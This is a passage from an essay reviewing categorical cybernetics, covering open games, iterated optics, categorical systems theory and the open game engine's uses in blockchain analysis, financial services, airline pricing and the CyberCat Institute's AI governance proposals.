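In another post for the CyberCat Institute (2024), Hedges acknowledged that almost every application beyond game theory needs iteration, and that the programme had been handling it "only semi-formally". His theory of iterated optics adds a starting value x₀ and an iterator i, a function that turns whatever comes back into the next input. If k is the rest of the system, which turns an input into a response, the process produces an endless sequence:

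x₀, i(k(x₀)), i(k(i(k(x₀)))), …

In the earlier learning example, where the layer has a single weight, the optimiser sends back a new weight and the iterator feeds it in again. The weight goes from 3 to 3.8, 4.28 and 4.568, and continues towards 5. To let a looping process connect to others, Hedges treats the value that goes round the loop as a parameter and attaches the starting value and iterator to the parameter's wire. This construction again combines optics with parameters, so it needs no new kind of mathematics.

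This fills the gap acknowledged in the 2021 paper only as far as describing the loop. With a step size of 0.6 instead of 0.1, the same diagram gives weights of 3, 7.8, 1.08 and 10.488, which swing further and further from 5. The theory of iterated optics has no general way to determine whether a feedback loop is stable, which is a basic question in control theory.

### Players inside the system

In Capucci's view, games had a different problem. The 2021 version of open games separated players from their decisions but still had no agents. An optimiser is a process attached to the parameter wires, whereas the players' goals were only a test that the analyst applied from outside, after closing the game. He credits his colleague Bruno Gavranović with insisting that this was a flaw.

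The solution is to send back the whole payoff function instead of a single payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose both players currently cooperate. Each receives a function that gives 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting if the other player doesn't change. Each player's goal, now a process on the parameter wires, selects defection, and the game moves to (D, D). There, the function gives 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so both players keep defecting. Capucci proved that in any game where finitely many players choose strategies simultaneously, the Nash equilibria are exactly the combinations of strategies that this process can leave unchanged.

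The new version also identifies a difference between games and learning. The gradient for two weights consists of the two separate gradients, so dividing it between two agents loses nothing. But dividing a payoff function between two players loses the outcomes that require both to change their moves. When both cooperate, for example, neither player's function includes (D, D), which is where they end up. If the players receive the undivided function, they act as a coalition and can compare joint moves. There is a standard way to break up a coalition, but no standard way to form one, because its members must first agree how to share the payoffs.

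We can know which outcomes reproduce themselves without knowing whether players will reach one. Suppose two friends want to meet at either of two cafés and start at different ones. If each always goes where the other was last time, they will keep swapping cafés and never meet, even though meeting at either café would be an equilibrium. Capucci left the study of such paths to later work, along with a compositional method for finding equilibria.

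### Systems theory as an alternative base

Both repairs drew on a neighbouring field in which David Jaz Myers, David Spivak, Sophie Libkind and others study systems in general, whether or not anyone controls them. In his post on iteration, Hedges credits Myers's book *Categorical Systems Theory* as a strong influence, and Capucci wanted to find equilibria using methods from it.

In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) let the modeller specify what counts as a system, what its interface with the outside world is, how interfaces connect, and what it means to map one system to another. The two functions that describe a machine with memory, one from its state to its output and the other from its state and input to its next state, form a lens. But the theory also covers differential equations, diagrams that combine by gluing their parts together, and systems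 that share variables without sending anything to each other. A battery and a resistor in a circuit, for instance, have the same voltage across them, and it would be artificial to call that voltage the output of one and the input of the other.

Libkind and Myers object that treating systems as arrows in a category presupposes a clean division into inputs and outputs. They also want maps between systems with different interfaces, because such maps can represent steady states, simulations and proofs of stability. Earlier theories often lacked these maps. A classic proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system approaches rest. In the example with the weight, the squared distance from 5 falls at every step when the step size is 0.1 and rises when it is 0.6. The theory can represent such a function, but someone still has to find it.

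Systems theory is weaker at handling goals. A Markov decision process can be a system in Libkind and Myers's sense, but describing it as one is a different task from working out how to act in it. In his 2022 talk on the two fields, Capucci tried to add control and found that he needed a third kind of arrow in addition to the two systems theory already uses. He had definitions and a promising treatment of Nash equilibria, but much of the theory remained to be built. He ended by asking whether it could be used to prove theorems that hold across different kinds of systems.

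| Task | Parametrised optics | Categorical systems theory |
|---|---|---|
| Sending gradients, payoffs or evidence back through stages | Main strength | Possible with lenses, but not the main aim |
| Choosing actions | Goals attached to the parameter wires | Needs extra structure |
| Repeated steps | Iterated optics | Built in |
| Continuous time | Unsolved for control problems | Includes differential equations |
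| Shared variables without a direction | Poor fit | Covered |
| Steady states and stability | No general treatment | Represented by maps between systems |

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto explain the underlying difference well by comparing their work with control engineers' signal flow diagrams. Those diagrams join systems in a "space-like" way, connecting ones that run at the same time, whereas their own optics join in a "time-like" way, one step after another. A theory of cybernetics needs both. Systems theory already has room for lenses as one way of connecting things, so it is the better base for the field Hedges defined in 2019, with optics handling the information that comes back. Smithe's *Compositional Active Inference II* (2022) works towards such a theory by relating inference problems to the dynamical systems that solve them.

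## Whether the shared language has proved useful

Much of the programme's work so far redescribes methods specialists already had, such as value iteration and Q-learning. Some doubters suspect it will never do more. Hedges also wants it to do more, so the dispute is largely about whether he and his colleagues have achieved that.

### Two general complaints

The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the broader complaint in *Cybernetics* (1996), a page of notes on the original movement. He agreed that control in animals, machines and societies has common features, but thought them very general, such as the need for feedback and for a channel to carry information. He argued that the separate fields had already absorbed these ideas, so the burden of proof lay with anyone still hoping for a science of communication and control. In August 2021 he added that this had been "a little harsh", because he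 had been too optimistic in assuming that people already understood the need for a working feedback channel wherever it mattered.

Shalizi was writing about cybernetics in general, decades before Hedges's manifesto. The best reply to him is that the programme's common structure is much more specific than "feedback". The rule for joining lenses determines what each stage must send back, whether gradients or payoffs. That answers the charge of vagueness, but an engineer or an economist could still ask what the rule lets them do.

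The other complaint is that category theorists only rename things. They like to say that one thing is "just" another thing in some category. In 2018 the mathematician Joe Moeller joked that this should be called "justification", and John Baez, a prominent category theorist, replied, "This also explains why people hate category theorists." The exchange is in the archive of the Category Theory Zulip, an online forum. Hedges, who shares the joke, once looked up the Fourier transform in a category theorists' encyclopedia hoping for such a sentence, and was disappointed to find a normal article.

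Hedges started a more serious discussion on the same forum by warning that many applied category theorists would be shocked when they met real problems. He wrote that even for open games, problems that fit without unreasonable amounts of hacking are "like gold dust". Jade Master replied that the goal could be to clarify the principles of applied subjects, not to produce useful applications. Martti Karvonen answered that a practitioner must at least agree that something has become clearer. Hedges sets a higher standard than either of them. He thinks that applied category theory will fail if too many of its researchers leave the practical work to others, and that they must be ready to continue with other methods where categorical ones no longer help.

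### What the open game engine computes

Hedges's main attempt at an application is the open game engine, a Haskell program for building and analysing games. The user describes a game and proposes a strategy for every decision, and the original version of the engine checks whether those strategies form an equilibrium. For each decision, it holds the other strategies fixed and compares the payoffs of every available move. If another move would do better than the proposed one, the engine prints the player's name, the better move and both payoffs.

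The method doesn't find equilibria by itself. In his 2020 talk on the "long road to practical applications", Hedges called it "guess and check". A suitable problem has to be big enough to make building a model from parts worthwhile but small enough for someone to guess the answer, and he admitted that there might be no such problems.

He also described a failed attempt, with the economist Philipp Zahn, to model an auction followed by a resale market. Bidders in such an auction may bid high because they value the item or because they expect to resell it. The game was too big for them to guess its equilibria. The standard model uses continuous quantities, which the engine couldn't handle, and Zahn wanted results for whole families of games with varying parameters.

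A model of farmers sharing an irrigation channel went better. Each farmer is tempted to take too much water, so the model includes a monitor who can punish rule-breakers. The monitor also needs a reason to do the job, and one idea is to give them the plot at the bottom of the channel. Hedges and his collaborators could build the model in steps, but they had to design the early steps with the later ones in mind, and he concluded that designing good abstractions "will always be an art form".

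### A blockchain protocol from model to result

The CyberCat Institute's *A Software Engine For Game Theoretic Modelling* (2022) models a larger example, a simplified version of the rules for adding new blocks of transactions to the Ethereum blockchain. In each round, a proposer may add a block to the chain, and two validators vote for the block they consider its legitimate end. Participants earn rewards in the next round if their choices are on the chain with the most voting weight.

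The modellers wrote small open games for the proposer's decision, a validator's decision and the payments, and joined them into a full round. They can change how validators are paid by editing only one component, as long as its inputs and outputs stay the same. To analyse the round, they supplied a context consisting of the chain at the start and a function giving the payoffs each choice would earn in the next round.

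In the first analysis, nobody has tampered with the chain, and everyone follows the rules. The engine finds no profitable deviation, so honest play is an equilibrium, as Ethereum's designers intended. In the second, the previous proposer has deliberately held back a block, so the honest participants in this round start from a manipulated chain. The delay can draw votes away from the honest proposer, and the modellers conclude that it leaves the protocol open to attack.

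Researchers already knew about this attack, and one of them had pointed the modellers to it. The model also does not represent time, although the attack depends on delay, so the modellers had to put the effects of the delay into the context by hand. The example shows that the engine can represent a realistic protocol and that the parts are easy to change. Using the engine to find a previously unknown attack would have been much stronger evidence of usefulness.

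### A client and an outside tester

The consulting firm 20squares has used open games for at least one documented client, the cryptocurrency company Manifold Finance. *Using Open Games to Model Real-Life Financial Services* (Bacha, Genovese and Zahn, 2023) describes the work. Manifold wanted to let customers reserve space for future transactions at today's price. A customer gains if the price then rises, and Manifold gains if it falls.

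The model showed that the deal makes sense only if both sides are risk-averse. The paper that introduced the mechanism had already reached this result, but the new model also calculated how high the fees had to be for different degrees of risk aversion. A company deciding what to charge could use those numbers. This account comes from the client and the consultants, so it isn't independent.

Fabrizio Genovese, one of the consultants, had severely criticised his own field in the forum discussion. He complained that the community settled for toy models, and said that people who claim category theory can improve a subject should persist until outsiders are convinced. The Manifold project is a fair attempt to meet that standard.

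In *Using the Open Game engine to model MEV*, Abel Jansma tested the engine as an outside user. MEV is the profit that whoever assembles a block can make by choosing and ordering its transactions. In a simple test with four token trades, Jansma proposed an order that earned 0.04 tokens, and the engine correctly found another that earned 0.16.

He then let the block's proposer also bet on the exchange rate. The engine accepted "no bet, original order" as an equilibrium, with a profit of 0.16. But the proposer could earn 8.16 by betting 8 tokens and placing the bet straight after two trades that push the rate past the winning threshold. The engine missed this because it checked the bet and the ordering separately, and neither change is profitable without the other.

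This is the problem of the player with two switches, which the 2021 framework solves by grouping decisions under one agent. Jansma's model did not use this solution. It was built with the engine, the standard tool, and Hedges wrote in 2025 that the engine's basic definition of an open game is older than the papers that changed how he and his colleagues think about the subject.

Jansma also ran into a problem of scale. A block of eight transactions has 40,320 possible orders, which took about 45 seconds to check on a laptop. At the same speed, ten transactions would take more than an hour. Compositionality did not help, because choosing an order is a single decision with a huge number of options.

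Other researchers are working on the same questions with different tools. Rain (2025), in *Automated Security Analysis of Blockchain Protocols*, combines ordinary game trees with automated reasoning and payoffs written as symbols instead of numbers. Symbols can stand for a range of values, so this approach looks better suited to the families of games that Zahn wanted to study. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) treats a protocol as several games interacting across its application, network and consensus layers, and uses this to find weak incentives. There is clearly demand for modular analysis of blockchains, but the open game engine has competition.

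### From checking strategies to learning them

The best practical evidence for a shared language is that the Open Game Engine can now learn strategies as well as check them. Hedges explains how in the CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025). In the theory, the equilibrium check returns true or false. If it returns the payoff instead, an optimiser can repeatedly adjust the strategy to increase that payoff. The engine already passes payoffs back through the stages of a game, as value iteration requires, so most of it can stay unchanged.

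Karachalias and van der Silk (2022) built on this connection in *Reinforcement Learning for Open Games*. They linked the engine's library to RLlib, a Python toolkit for reinforcement learning, so that users could train players instead of writing every strategy by hand.

However, the theory came after the method. Hedges first used the engine in this way in 2019, to reproduce a model in which people decide whether to invest in preventing environmental collapse. The results matched those of an existing program, but running 200 rounds used about 5 gigabytes of memory and "almost melted" his laptop. He says that no theory explained at the time why the method worked, and that the explanation came slowly over the next few years. The shared mathematics explained an improvised method that already worked, which has some value but is less impressive than predicting its success in advance.

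By June 2025, Hedges and his colleagues had spent six months on a pilot project with a major airline, using the engine to set ticket prices that take competitors into account. Connecting flights divide this market naturally into parts. The team can fix one airline's pricing policy and learn the best response to it, which has strong convergence guarantees. It can also train both airlines' policies at once, which has few guarantees but, in the team's experience, usually works very well. Hedges expects the method to outperform traditional modelling but gives no figures.

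In the same post, he in effect answers the complaint about renaming. In the role he wants for it, category theory brings compositionality to a new subject as its one contribution "and then exits the picture", leaving the rest to economics, computer science and data science. On this view, the test of the programme is whether it makes models easier to build and change. The evidence on that is encouraging, but almost all of it comes from the people building the models.

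### Hiding the category theory

Hedges's model for success is the ZX calculus, a language of diagrams for quantum computing. Its users can do new work without knowing the category theory underneath. One of its researchers described that theory on the forum as "in the basement". Hedges plans for people to be able to use open games in the same way. He said that one could present the foundations of open games without category theory, and that he uses it because it matches the way he likes to think.

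It is fair to ask what the category theory is for in that case. The usual answer is that it helps researchers discover the tool. The forum's members disagreed about whether this was true even of the ZX calculus. One said that its inventors had started from an application, while another pointed out that one of the inventors had been writing category-theoretic papers on quantum protocols a few years earlier.

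The CyberCat Institute is also designing a programming language in which every program is an optic. Programmers would write in a language that looks roughly like Python, and a compiler would translate their code into a smaller "kernel" language, which follows the category theory closely and tracks information travelling both forwards and backwards. Even routine features take some thought. For instance, many languages let a program choose its next step by the form of its data, but it isn't obvious how this should work when information also travels backwards.

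The series of posts on the design had reached its fourth part by December 2025, but there is no sign of a finished compiler or any users. Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, lists Hedges among the people at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a non-profit that does related work designing programming languages based on category theory. The lab receives funding from ARIA, a British government research agency, under a £59 million programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI.

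### The Institute and its ventures

The CyberCat Institute began as a network of researchers in 2022 and became an incorporated non-profit in 2024. It aims to take ideas from basic research to new companies, and planned to launch one or two technologies a year. Its first company, 20squares, started in 2023 and sells analysis based on the open game engine. The Institute says that 20squares is profitable and that money from the company funded the Institute's launch.

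The Institute also reports that in 2024 an international airline became a client for its pricing technology and a quantum cryptography project raised "significant venture funding". It names neither the airline nor the investors, and gives no sums. Quantum cryptography is not closely related to control, learning and games, so that project's success would be weak evidence for categorical cybernetics.

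In 2020, Hedges said that the work was not publishable in economics venues and had not proved worthwhile for his collaborators. He thought it might have a place in business, but called that "risky".

Investment can be a poor guide to usefulness, as Baez's account of the AI company Symbolica illustrates. Its main investor put in another $30 million after Bruno Gavranović, a co-author of the 2021 framework, and other researchers wrote a paper on a categorical theory of neural networks. The company hired several category theorists, but its founder was never fully convinced and later fired some of them.

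Getting practitioners to switch is a problem throughout applied category theory. Wolchover's *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (2026) describes StockFlow, a program that lets specialists combine their models of an epidemic. A computer scientist who worked on Canada's pandemic response helped to develop it, but it has not spread among epidemiologists. Amar Hadzihasanovic, who works in the field, told Wolchover that people ask how long it would take to rebuild their models, and that they would have to do a lot of work well before seeing any benefit. Hedges's 2020 slides list a "very steep learning curve" among the drawbacks of open games.

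### Proposals on AI and governance

On its website, the Institute now describes its mission as "Governance and control for the age of AI". Its specific proposals on AI safety are older. As of December 2025, it had filed only three posts under that subject, none later than March 2024.

The CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023) warns that economic decisions made by AI may look independent but be secretly connected, because competing firms buy the same pricing software or consult the same AI model. The Institute proposes to simulate markets and supply chains in which AI systems make the decisions, and to use the results to inform regulation. The engine suits this because a modeller can change how a player decides without changing the rest of the game.

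Part of this already existed when the Institute made the proposal. The engine could call a Q-learning program, and the Institute's researchers had studied whether such programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement. They found that the effect depends on how the programs are trained, and that it disappears when the programs train independently in simulated markets. Connecting a language model was still a plan. The Institute also says its models are a hundred times faster and cheaper to build than traditional ones, though no more accurate in themselves. It offers no measurements for this figure.

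The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) makes a more ambitious proposal, to build preferences into the structure of a neural network. Engineers can already design a network that respects the geometry of images, whatever it learns in training. Similarly, a designer would decide which states of the world the system should bring about or avoid, and the network's structure would guarantee that it acts accordingly. The first step would be to study how preferences, which guide a system's actions, relate to the loss that training minimises.

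The main difficulty is that a system can act only on its own model of the world. If the model is wrong, the system may bring about a bad state even though its actions fit the designer's preferences perfectly, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the model. The Institute acknowledges this and suggests learning better models with reinforcement learning methods that have provable accuracy. It called the post "essentially a pitch" for a project that had no funding, and has not reported building or testing such a network.

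The CyberCat Institute's work on governance has so far consisted of bringing researchers together. *Mathematics for Governance Design* (2024) describes an Edinburgh workshop, funded by the International Centre for Mathematical Sciences, with roughly equal numbers of social scientists and category theorists. One aim was to turn the written rules of institutions into games that researchers could analyse. Earlier attempts to translate language into open games required someone to work out the meaning of each word by hand, which is practical only for tiny examples. Hedges hopes to use institutional grammar, social scientists' standard way of breaking rules into parts, as an intermediate step between the written rules and the games. He did not expect immediate technical results, but the organisers were already planning a second workshop.
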